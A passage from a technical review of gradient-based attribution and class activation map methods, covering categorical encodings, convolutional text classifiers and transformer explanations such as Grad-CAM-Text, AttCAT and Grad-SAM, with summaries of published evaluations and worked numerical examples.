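The evidence is mixed. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that estimated effects matched true effects about as closely as the true effects from different models matched each other. That is good enough for many purposes, but it is a lenient standard where the models disagree. Sasse et al. also report that the approximation is robust to the choice of architecture.

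Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found that gradients estimate the effect of swapping one letter in an RNA sequence much better for some models than for others. The networks they compared, which recognise protein-coding RNA, included one with an F1 score of 0.961 and a weaker one with 0.911. Even the best gradient-based estimate for the stronger network was substantially worse than the worst one for the weaker network. The stronger network reacted more to context, for example to a mutation that introduces a stop signal early in the coding region. The effect of a letter then depends on its neighbours, which a single gradient cannot represent. Averaging gradients over part of the way to the new letter, a variant of integrated gradients, predicted the true effects better than the plain estimate. Good estimates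 on one network don't guarantee good ones on another, so anyone who relies on them should test a sample of real swaps on the network in question.

### How the coding changes the attribution

The same category can get a different attribution depending on how the modeller turns it into numbers. With one-hot coding, a country column with 190 countries becomes 190 columns, and each row has a 1 in one of them and 0 in the rest. A common attribution method, gradient times input, multiplies each input number by its gradient, so every absent category gets zero. In the colour example, the one-hot gradient (2, −2, 6) becomes (2, 0, 0), which removes the largest number, the 6 for blue. This is a reasonable account of what the row contains, but it doesn't show whether another colour would have changed the result. Modellers also often leave out one column because the others imply it. A row with that category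 then has only zeros in that feature's remaining columns, and gradient times input gives the feature no attribution.

Even the number for the category that is present can be arbitrary. Suppose one linear model adds 2 for red, 0 for green and 5 for blue, while another starts from a constant of 2 and adds 0, −2 and 3. Both models give the scores 2, 0 and 5, so they agree on every valid row, but gradient times input gives red 2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

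Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) explain this geometrically in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. The entries of a one-hot vector always sum to 1, so all data lie on a flat surface called a simplex. Training does little to determine how the network behaves off that surface, but the gradient may point there. In convolutional networks for DNA, the angle between the gradient and the surface exceeded 30 degrees at about 20–40% of positions and 60 degrees at about 5–15%.

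Their correction takes the average of the gradient over all categories at a position and subtracts it from each entry there. In both linear models, red then gets −1/3, which is its score of 2 minus the average score of 7/3. On artificial DNA sequences with known patterns, the correction consistently brought attributions closer to the truth. HotFlip's estimates don't need it, because subtracting the same average from two entries doesn't change their difference. Actually swapping one category for another doesn't need it either, because the input stays on the surface.

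Integer codes are more compact but impose a false order. If red is 1, green is 2 and blue is 3, green lies between the other two. A network with hidden layers can learn to treat the codes separately, but the gradient at green is still a single slope, which implies that changing green to red and changing green to blue have effects of equal size and opposite sign. If the network's scores for red, green and blue are 5, 0 and 5, both changes raise the score by 5, which no single slope can represent. Gradient times input also depends on the numbering, and a category with the code 0 always gets an attribution of zero.

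A learned embedding avoids the false order but divides the feature among several coordinates. Suppose a category has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient is (1, 1.5). The products are 2 and −1.5, which sum to 0.5. The separate products mean little, because an equivalent network could mix the coordinates and undo this in its next layer. The sum would stay the same after mixing. Adding absolute values instead gives 3.5, but that total would change after mixing, and it loses the sign.

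The sum still depends on where the embedding space places zero, which is arbitrary. Adding (1, 0) to every embedding and adjusting the next layer's constants to compensate leaves all predictions unchanged but raises the sum from 0.5 to 1.5. Integrated gradients at least requires the user to choose the reference point explicitly, as a baseline.

### Where, but not which value

Grad-CAM doesn't compute gradients for these codes, because its backpropagation stops at the feature map. Suppose that in the colour example a layer computes $e^2$ as its activation and passes it on unchanged as the score. The gradient with respect to the activation is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the colour column a value of 1 if the row contains red, 1 if it contains green, and 9 if it contains blue. The map for a red row contains only the value for red. To get the value for blue, someone has to put blue into the row and run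 the network again, and comparing the two scores then gives the change of +8 without any map. HiResCAM has the same limit. Continuing backpropagation to the one-hot vector would give an estimate for every colour, but that is HotFlip's calculation, with the errors described above.

Dash and Bornelöv (2025), in *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, applied both Grad-CAM and actual letter swaps to a convolutional network that predicts how active a yeast gene will be from 110 letters of DNA. They ran Grad-CAM on 71,103 test sequences. For the swaps, they made 240 altered copies of each sequence they examined, three for each of 80 positions. The two methods largely agreed on which patterns mattered, but the swaps outlined them more clearly and also gave each letter a signed effect. For example, a pattern called IME1 had a neutral or weakly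 positive effect alone, but a strongly negative one where it occurred with another pattern, UME6.

Knowing the location is therefore sometimes enough. A biologist looking for regulatory patterns can read the letters at the marked positions. If a map marks the word "dreadful" in a review, the reader sees which word it is and can usually guess the direction of its effect. The direction is harder to guess in a table, even though the value is visible. A mark on "age: 34" doesn't show whether the applicant's age counted as too low or too high, or whether an age of 40 would have changed the prediction. Even for text, this defence of Grad-CAM requires each cell of the map to correspond to a single word, but the filters of a convolutional text classifier usually cover several words at once.

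## Convolutional text classifiers

In a convolutional text classifier, each cell of a feature map corresponds to a group of neighbouring words, usually two to five. A class activation map can show which groups raised the score, but not which word within a group was responsible. Most of these networks follow the design in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). The early studies of class activation maps for text, from 2017 to 2020, describe these networks, which transformers have now replaced for most language tasks.

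### What one cell covers

Kim's network uses word embeddings of 300 numbers. A filter spans all 300 and covers $h$ neighbouring words, so it can slide in only one direction, along the sentence. At each position $i$ it computes

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ holds the embeddings of the $h$ words that start at word $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the filter's weights, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A sentence of $n$ words gives a feature map of $n-h+1$ values. Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths: three, four and five words. Max pooling leaves one number per filter, and a fully connected layer turns these 300 numbers into class scores. Later versions often use groups of two to four words and add a hidden layer before the scores. Despite its simplicity, the network beat the best earlier results on four of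 seven benchmarks.

A three-word filter turns a review of 20 words into 18 values, each of which belongs to three words at once. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, showed how to recover the missing detail. Before the constant and the nonlinear function, a filter's output is a sum with one term per word, so it splits exactly into word scores. For one filter in a network trained on product reviews, the split looks like this:

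| Word group | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

"Good" adds 2.80 both times, and "not" subtracts 3.40. A map over the filter's outputs shows only the totals, so "is not good" looks like a weak match, but the map doesn't show that "not" is the reason. Splitting the total by word works only for the first convolutional layer, because filters in deeper layers receive activations that each depend on several words.

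Max pooling keeps the highest-scoring word group for each filter, even if nothing in the text matches that filter. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and discarded the pooled values below it. On short film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values without loss of accuracy. A list of all pooled word groups would therefore include many that hardly matter, although their low activations should keep them faint in a heatmap.

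The word groups that do affect the prediction can also look like mistakes to a reader. In a network trained on reviews of local businesses, a filter that counted towards "positive" responded strongly to "go wrong", because reviewers mostly used the phrase in "can't go wrong". A heatmap that marked "go wrong" as positive would be faithful to this network, but a person would probably take it for an error.

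### Dividing a group's value among its words

Readers want values for single words, but CAM gives values for groups of words, so the group values have to be converted. In *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2017) replaced Kim's max pooling with average pooling, which makes CAM possible, and computed the CAM value of every group of three, four or five words. For each filter width, a word's score is the average value of all groups that contain it, and its final score is the sum over the three widths.

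This blurs the map, because neighbouring words share groups. Suppose "entertaining" were the only word that mattered in "this film is actually quite entertaining", so that every group containing it had the same value and all other groups had zero. Its neighbours would still receive part of its score. The last column of the table gives the size of this effect, next to the scores Lee and colleagues reported.

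| Word | Reported score | As a share of the score for "entertaining" | Share expected from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | 0.0145 | 4% | 0% |
| film | 0.0291 | 8% | 7% |
| is | 0.1324 | 38% | 22% |
| actually | 0.2183 | 62% | 48% |
| quite | 0.2561 | 73% | 74% |
| entertaining | 0.3496 | 100% | 100% |

Averaging alone would produce most of the rise towards the end of the sentence. "Actually" and "is" score somewhat higher than averaging would explain, so they may have contributed something themselves, but it's impossible to tell from the scores.

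Lee and colleagues also counted which words most often ranked among the top five in a review. For negative film reviews, "the" came first in all five versions of their network. Raw counts favour common words, and the blurring may also have raised the count for "the". The version with fixed embeddings had the lowest accuracy on English film reviews, 77.5%, yet Lee and colleagues thought its highlights worked well because they included many emotional words. A version whose embeddings started from random values reached 84.4% but highlighted the fewest emotional words. Someone who chose between these two versions by how many emotional words they highlighted would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

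*Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news* (Guélorget, Icard and colleagues, 2021) applies CAM to a classifier of news articles and gives the whole value of each cell to the word at its centre. It keeps the signs, so the map shows words that counted against a class as well as for it. The network has three convolutional layers with filters five words wide, so each cell of the last layer depends on 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 words. The map looks sharper than an averaged one, but a word's colour may come from another word up to six places away.

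### Grad-CAM-Text

For networks with max pooling and hidden layers, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, developed Grad-CAM-Text. Let $v_k$ be the pooled value of filter $k$ and $y^c$ the score of class $c$. The effect of the filter is

$$E^c_k = \left|\max\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial v_k},\,0\right)\right| v_k$$

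Grad-CAM-Text uses one gradient per filter and does not average over positions. It multiplies the gradient by the activation and assigns the product to the one word group that produced the maximum. In this respect it is closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM, despite its name, and it would likewise mark only "dreadful" in the review that contains both "dreadful" and "awful".

Grad-CAM-Text also drops the filters with a negative gradient before summing, whereas Grad-CAM removes negative values after summing the channels. Replacing the maximum in the Grad-CAM-Text formula with a minimum selects the negative-gradient filters instead, which gives a separate list of evidence against the class.

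The next step turns filter effects into word effects. If $N_k$ is the word group that filter $k$ selected, the effect of word $i$ is the sum over all filters whose group contains it:

$$E^c_{w_i} = \sum_{k:\, w_i \in N_k} E^c_k$$

Finally, the method adds up the word effects within each selected group and shows the groups with the highest totals, leaving out any that overlap.

Suppose one filter selects "was not good" with an effect of 2, and another selects "not good" with an effect of 1. "Was" gets 2, while "not" and "good" get 3 each. The total is 8 for the longer group and 6 for the shorter one, although the two filters together had an effect of only 3. The totals can therefore be used to rank the groups, but not to divide the score among them. They also favour long groups, because word effects are never negative and an extra word can't lower the total. Even the individual effects are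 estimates because of the hidden layer, for the reasons that apply to HiResCAM in such networks.

In one review from the study, a customer complained that the handles of a kitchen tool "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". Grad-CAM-Text gave "comfortably in my hand" as its first piece of evidence for the class "positive". The widest filters covered four words, so a filter that responded to this phrase could not also cover "didn't". The network gave "positive" a probability of only 0.514, and the highlight may well show accurately how it reached that result.

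### Nine methods and 488 participants

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine ways of choosing words to highlight. Random selection, LRP and DeepLIFT each had two versions, one that picked single words and one that picked groups of two to four words. LRP and DeepLIFT pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer. LIME picked single words, while Grad-CAM-Text and a method based on decision trees trained to imitate the network's last layers picked groups.

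The classifiers had 50 filters for each width of two, three and four words, then a hidden layer of 150 units. One sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. Their F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.94, respectively. Each of three tasks used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, and had 900 questions per dataset. For the reviews, 367 crowd workers took part, and three answered each question. The abstracts needed specialist knowledge, so 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered those questions, one person per question.

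A method gained 1 point for a confident right answer and 0.5 for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. Each table cell gives the average score for Amazon, then for arXiv.

| Method | Exposing the worse network | Justifying a prediction | Checking an uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
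| Random groups | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, groups | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, groups | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
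| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

In the first task, participants saw the same text twice, with highlights from two networks that had predicted the same class, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had deliberately made one network worse by stopping its training after one pass through the data for the Amazon reviews, and by training it on a narrow range of topics for the arXiv abstracts. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score on Amazon, 0.07, but this did not differ significantly from random highlighting. On arXiv, when both networks had classified the abstract correctly, the group versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22, while Grad-CAM-Text scored −0.04.

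For the second task, participants saw the three strongest pieces of evidence but not the text, and guessed the class. The network had given its predicted class a probability above 0.9. When that prediction was wrong, a method earned points if participants guessed the same wrong class. LIME did best, followed by Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees. On Amazon, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.64 for right predictions and 0.66 for wrong ones, whereas LRP with word groups fell from 0.45 for right predictions to 0.08 for wrong ones. On arXiv, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.65 for right predictions and 0.41 for wrong ones.

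The third task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the probabilities and the evidence for and against the predicted class, again without the text, and guessed the true class. With Grad-CAM-Text they scored 0.51 on Amazon when the network was right and −0.42 when it was wrong. The pattern was similar for all methods, including the random ones, so participants seem largely to have followed the network's prediction whatever the evidence was. The group version of LRP was the most consistent across the two datasets. In one case it listed "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics, but the participant recognised the phrase as computer science and correctly overruled the network.

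The three workers who answered each Amazon question often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.05 for the first task, 0.27 for the second and 0.21 for the third. Some of the disagreement was only about how confident they were. If confidence is ignored, kappa rises to 0.37 for the second task and 0.50 for the third but stays near 0.05 for the first. Only one participant answered each arXiv question, so agreement can't be measured there.

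Presentation also affected the answers. Participants tended to prefer explanations that listed more evidence, and some gave lower ratings to highlights that crossed a sentence boundary. In the second task, LRP and DeepLIFT did better with groups of words than with single words, and on arXiv even random groups did slightly better than random single words. Grad-CAM-Text had no single-word version and LIME had no group version, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of which evidence was chosen from the effect of how much context was shown.

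None of these tasks measures faithfulness directly. The second comes closest, because a method had to reproduce the network's class even when that class was wrong. But a method that knew the predicted class could score well by picking words typical of it, such as positive adjectives, without access to the network's computation. This approach would fail in the first task, where both networks had predicted the same class, and Grad-CAM-Text gave people no measurable help there. That result isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because crowd workers may be unable to tell a good network from a mediocre one even from accurate highlights. The study included no deletion test, which could have shown whether the result came from unfaithful highlights or from the workers' difficulty in comparing networks.

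### Heatmaps of legal sentences

Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020), in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, studied how the choice of word vectors changes which parts of a sentence a network uses. They compared heatmaps by calculation instead of asking people. Their main dataset contains sentences from 50 decisions on American veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder, sorted into six types such as evidence, finding and legal rule. A second dataset contains sentences from court decisions, graded by how useful they are for interpreting one statutory provision. The classifier has one convolutional layer, average pooling and fully connected layers. If the pooling covers the whole sentence, Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm in this network.

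The first of their two measures is the share of positions in a heatmap $v$ of length $n$ whose value exceeds a fraction $t$ of the maximum:

$$F(v,t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i : v_i > t\,\max(v)\}\big|$$

The second, $I$, compares two heatmaps of the same sentence. It is the number of positions above the threshold in both heatmaps, divided by the number above it in at least one. With a threshold of 0.3, the heatmaps (0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.1, 0) each have two of four positions above the threshold, so $F$ is 0.5 for both. One position is above it in both heatmaps and three are above it in at least one, so $I$ is 1/3.

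The inputs were of two kinds. Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while BERT, a transformer, computes a vector for each token from the whole sentence. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The figures are for the veterans' claims:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | $F$ at 0.15 | $F$ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, news articles | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Law2vec, legal texts | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
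| word2vec, court decisions (768 numbers per word) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT, trained on a small set of court decisions | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Górski and colleagues conclude that a network with DistilBERT vectors tends to use a larger part of the sentence than one with word2vec or Law2vec. This holds at the lower threshold, but at 0.5 Law2vec scores higher than DistilBERT. BERT itself scores the same as or lower than the word2vec versions at both thresholds, so the two kinds of vector don't differ consistently. $F$ is also a poor indicator of quality, as the classifier with an accuracy of 0.42 has the highest value at 0.5.

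Heatmaps based on two sets of legal word2vec vectors overlapped most, with an $I$ of 0.65 at a threshold of 0.15. For word2vec and DistilBERT, $I$ was 0.44, not far above the roughly 0.39 expected by chance if 48% and 67% of the positions were selected at random.

They then used the heatmaps to collect the most important words from each training sentence in a single list, and deleted all other words from the test sentences. Accuracy stayed at 0.70 with word2vec vectors from news articles and at 0.85 with DistilBERT. This is a weak deletion test, because a word had to be important in only one training sentence to be on the list, so common words would nearly always be kept. In the paper's one example, only the word "unmistakable" is deleted. Without a comparison in which the same number of words is deleted at random, we can't rule out that accuracy stayed the same only because the procedure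 deleted very little.

### Vectors that already contain their context

A deeper problem with comparing word2vec and BERT is that their maps trace the score back to different things. A word2vec map traces it to groups of words. In BERT, the vector at each position already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the map traces the score only to groups of positions.

Suppose an encoder such as BERT gives "good" the value +1 on its own and −1 after "not", and always gives "not" the value 0. The classifier adds these values, so "not good" scores −1. A signed map assigns 0 to "not" and −1 to "good". This describes the classifier's last steps exactly, but it doesn't show that deleting "not" would raise the score from −1 to +1. HiResCAM has the same problem in images, where it attributes to a cell evidence from elsewhere in the cell's receptive field. With BERT, the receptive field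 is the whole sentence, however narrow the filters on top are.

Guélorget and colleagues avoided BERT for this reason. They noted that its vectors would include the influence of neighbouring words without explaining it, so they chose vectors that don't depend on the sentence. Their three convolutional layers also mix words, but only within 13 positions. Tracing a score back to the words themselves means continuing the calculation through the encoder to its input embeddings.

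Recurrent networks raise the same issue, since they read a text in order and update an internal state at each step. Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, applied Grad-CAM to three character-level detectors of phishing emails. They wanted networks small enough to run in a browser extension on an ordinary laptop, which is one reason people still train such models. The most accurate detector was recurrent, at 97.7%, while the convolutional one reached 93.7%. In a recurrent network that reads from left to right, the output at one character depends on all the characters before it, so a letter may be red in the heatmap because of something much earlier in the email.

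Chiper and Ionescu show maps for a few selected emails, and these look sensible. In phishing emails, the maps highlight web addresses, HTML tags and phrases such as "CLICK HERE". In a harmless email that the detector had flagged by mistake, they highlight the symbols in a piece of program code. Chiper and Ionescu did not delete the highlighted characters to see whether the prediction changed, or compare Grad-CAM with another method.

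### Document ranking and a recent deletion test

Text can resemble an image when a search engine compares a query with a document. Choi, Choi and Rhee (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Ranking Models using Grad-CAM*, studied a network that scores how well a document answers a query. Its input is a grid with a row for each query word and a column for each document word, where each cell holds the similarity of the two words' embeddings. The rows and columns follow word order, and ordinary Grad-CAM, including the averaging, produces a heatmap over word pairs. For the query "blood diseases that are sexually transmitted", the heatmap had a high value for "infection" and a much lower one for "prevention", although "prevention" was also similar to the query words.

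Choi and colleagues tested the maps by using them to pick a 20-word extract from each of 5,000 relevant documents. The baseline method chose the passage with the most query words, and theirs added a Grad-CAM value to each word's count. The two extracts were identical for 83% of documents. From the rest, they selected ten pairs that differed clearly and showed them to 87 people, who preferred the extract chosen with Grad-CAM in 78% of cases. The result suggests that the maps can improve search extracts in some cases, but ten hand-picked pairs can't show how often. The readers also judged relevance to the query, not whether the extract matched what the network had used.

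In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) ran deletion tests on a convolutional text classifier. Their network has 128 filters, each five words wide, average pooling and a single output unit. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from predictions on partly masked copies of the text. To delete a word, they replaced it with the padding symbol that fills up short texts.

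| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 1.25 |

Integrated gradients came first on all three criteria, but the test probably favoured it. The method used a text made entirely of padding as its baseline, so it measured contributions against the same symbol that the test then inserted. SHAP also used only 100 masked copies of each text, while LIME used about 1,000. On a recurrent network trained on the same articles, SHAP did best and integrated gradients was the slowest, so the ranking doesn't hold across architectures.

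In the convolutional network, the highlighted words clustered in short runs, which Siwek and colleagues attribute to filters that respond to word groups. Scores for single words therefore also reflect the width of the filters, though they can still differ within a run. Siwek and colleagues did not test a class activation map (CAM), although their network was suited to one. With average pooling and a single linear output, CAM divides the score before the final sigmoid exactly among the five-word groups, apart from a constant. A deletion test on those groups would have shown how much a reader loses by not knowing which of the five words mattered.

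## Transformer classifiers and generative language models

Transformers have no convolutional filters and therefore no feature maps. To draw a class activation map, a researcher has to choose other numbers inside the network to multiply by the gradient. Published methods use the vectors at each token's position, the attention weights the network uses to combine them, or both. Their results differ widely, and a high score at a word's position doesn't always mean the word mattered.

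### Token vectors and attention weights

A transformer turns each token into an embedding and passes these vectors through a stack of similar layers. BERT, in its standard size, has 12. Each layer contains several attention heads, also 12 in BERT, which mix information between positions. From the vector at every position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

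$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights for one position add up to 1, and the head's output there is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the position's previous vector (the skip connection). It then applies a small fully connected network to each position separately.

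BERT places an extra token, the classification token, before the text and computes the class scores from that token's final vector alone. The words can affect the scores only through attention, which carries information from their positions to the classification token.

Grad-CAM can be applied to a layer's token vectors by treating each coordinate as a channel and each position as a cell. In the last layer, however, averaging the gradient over positions gives misleading results, because the classifier uses only the classification token's final vector. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, with the value 2 for the classification token and 1 and −1 for two words, and the gradient is 3 at the classification token and 0 at both words. The average gradient is 1, so before the ReLU Grad-CAM gives the words 1 and −1, although neither value affected the score. If the average leaves out the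 classification token, the map is blank. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found that last-layer maps were nearly blank for this reason in vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

Grad-CAM can also be applied to attention weights. Each attention head has a grid of them, with a row and a column for every position, so BERT-base has 144 grids. A weight shows how much one position draws on another, but not whether this raises the class score. The gradient of the score with respect to the weight shows how fast the score would change if the weight increased.

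### AttCAT

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, start from the token vectors. If $h^l_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, they compute

$$\mathrm{CAT}^l_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h^l_{ij}}\,h^l_{ij}$$

This is HiResCAM's element-wise product, with positions as cells and coordinates as channels. AttCAT then multiplies the result by the token's attention weight $\bar A^l_i$, averaged over the heads, and adds up all layers:

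$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i = \sum_l \bar A^l_i\,\mathrm{CAT}^l_i$$

AttCAT keeps Grad-CAM's multiplication of activations by gradients. It drops the averaging over positions and the ReLU, because Qiang and colleagues wanted to show whether a word counted for or against the class.

In their example, BERT classified "I do not like this movie" as negative. "Not" gets 0.72 and "like" gets −0.37, which makes sense. But "this" gets −0.27, and it is hard to see why it should count against a negative classification almost as strongly as "like".

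Qiang and colleagues ran deletion tests on six text datasets. They removed the highest-scored words in steps of 10% and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. This measure, called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), is much like comprehensiveness averaged over several cut-offs. AttCAT had the highest AOPC on five datasets. Its lead over the best earlier method was large on IMDb film reviews (0.528 against 0.421) and small on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews (0.371 against 0.354). On the sixth dataset, which contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates, AttCAT scored 0.139 and an earlier method scored 0.145. The attention weights contributed much of the gain on long reviews, since the IMDb score was 0.406 without them.

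### Grad-SAM and gradient-weighted attention

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply the gradient by the attention weights instead. For $L$ layers, $M$ heads per layer and $N$ tokens, the score of token $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,\,m,\,i} A^{lm}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{lm}_{ij}}\right)$$

Grad-SAM scores a token highly if other positions give it much attention weight and more weight would raise the class score. It keeps Grad-CAM's ReLU but applies it to the gradients before summing. Barkan and colleagues found that most attention weights in BERT are close to zero and that many of these have negative gradients. Without the earlier ReLU, their combined effect can outweigh that of the few large weights with positive gradients.

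The ReLU made a large difference in their tests. When they kept only the highest-scored 30% of tokens in IMDb reviews and masked the rest, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.949 with Grad-SAM and 0.743 with the same formula without the ReLU, compared with 0.957 on the full text. On news articles, with 20% of tokens kept, the scores were 0.921 and 0.778. When they masked the top 20% instead, Grad-SAM had the strongest effect on three of four datasets. The exception was the news articles, where masking the words to which the classification token gave most weight lowered accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 14.0 for Grad-SAM.

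The sign of an attention gradient is less meaningful than it appears from the formula, because the weights for one position always add up to 1, so one can't rise unless another falls. Suppose a head gives two words a weight of 0.5 each, and the words would contribute 5 and 4 to the score if each had all the weight. The score is 4.5, the gradients are 5 and 4, and multiplying them by the weights gives 2.5 and 2. An equivalent network could lower both contributions by 6 and raise the constant in the output by 6. Every prediction would stay the same, but the gradients would be −1 and −2, so Grad-SAM would give both words zero.

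Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, also multiply attention weights by their gradients and remove negative products. Attention weights are never negative, so the ReLU removes the same entries as in Grad-SAM. The difference lies in how they combine the layers. They average over the heads of each layer and use the result to update a table $R$, which records how much each position has taken from each word:

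$$\bar A^l = \frac1M\sum_m \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{lm}}\odot A^{lm}\right)^{+},\qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^l R$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $+$ sets negative entries to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, because at first each position contains only its own word. After the last layer, the row of $R$ for the classification token gives the word scores.

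For example, suppose the position of "good" takes 0.5 from "not" in the first layer, and the classification token takes 0.8 from the position of "good" in the second. "Good" then scores 0.8 and "not" scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though the classification token took nothing directly from "not". Grad-SAM would average 0.8 and 0.5 into the two words' scores without following the path from one layer to the next.

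An earlier version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) replaces the raw attention weights with relevance scores from LRP. LRP covers all parts of the network, so this version also accounts for the value vectors. Its test on text measured how well it found passages that people had marked as decisive, which is evidence of plausibility.

| Method | Multiplied by the gradient | Is the gradient averaged over positions first? | Negative values | Combination of layers |
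|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps | Yes | Set to zero after summing the channels | Usually one layer |
| AttCAT | Token vectors | No | Kept | Sum, weighted by attention |
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights | No | Negative gradients set to zero | Average |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | Attention weights | No | Negative products set to zero | Follows paths through the layers |

All three transformer methods omit the averaging step that Grad-CAM uses to compute a single weight per channel, so results for them are not evidence about Grad-CAM as Selvaraju and colleagues defined it.

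### Different computations under one name

Many papers nonetheless report applying "Grad-CAM" to a transformer. Wall and colleagues searched three large open collections of computer vision and machine learning research for papers published since 2021, and found 175 that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on a vision transformer. Of these, 101 cited only the original paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library, 13 cited nothing, and 18 cited a suitable adaptation without stating that they had used it. Only 26 explained their adaptation or named one they followed.

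Those 26 papers contained 13 distinct methods. Some papers treated the coordinates of token vectors as channels, others used attention weights, and several did not specify exactly which point in the network they used. They also differed in how they treated the classification token and whether they combined the heads before or after removing negative values. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for one picture and one standard network. For their example photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from middle layers often looked more convincing than maps from the last layer.

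An author can therefore choose the most persuasive map, even unintentionally, and a reader who sees only the name "Grad-CAM" can't reproduce it. The maps were only illustrations in 135 of the 175 papers, but 17 used them for measurements and 23 built them into a larger method, where the choice could also change the results.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Chefer and colleagues used a baseline that applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer and treated its heads as channels. Wall and colleagues regard this as a heuristic, so even if it scores poorly, another version might score better. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that a method designed for one architecture may not transfer directly to another. The audit covers images, but applying Grad-CAM to a text transformer involves the same choices, so "Grad-CAM on BERT" is no better defined.

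### Scores for positions instead of words

Even a fully specified map may not show which words mattered to the prediction. At each layer of BERT, attention adds information from other positions to a word's vector, while the skip connection preserves part of the original word. Qiang and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, about three times as much information in BERT flows through skip connections as through attention. Each position therefore remains linked to its own word, but its score can also reflect any other word in the input.

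The two-word text "not good" shows what happens when a method adds up scores from several layers. Suppose the first layer processes the words separately, and each has the value 1 afterwards. The second layer subtracts twice the value of "not" from the value of "good", so the final value at the position of "good" is −1. That value is also the score for "positive".

| Gradient times value | "not" | "good" | Total |
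|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| After the second layer | 0 | −1 | −1 |
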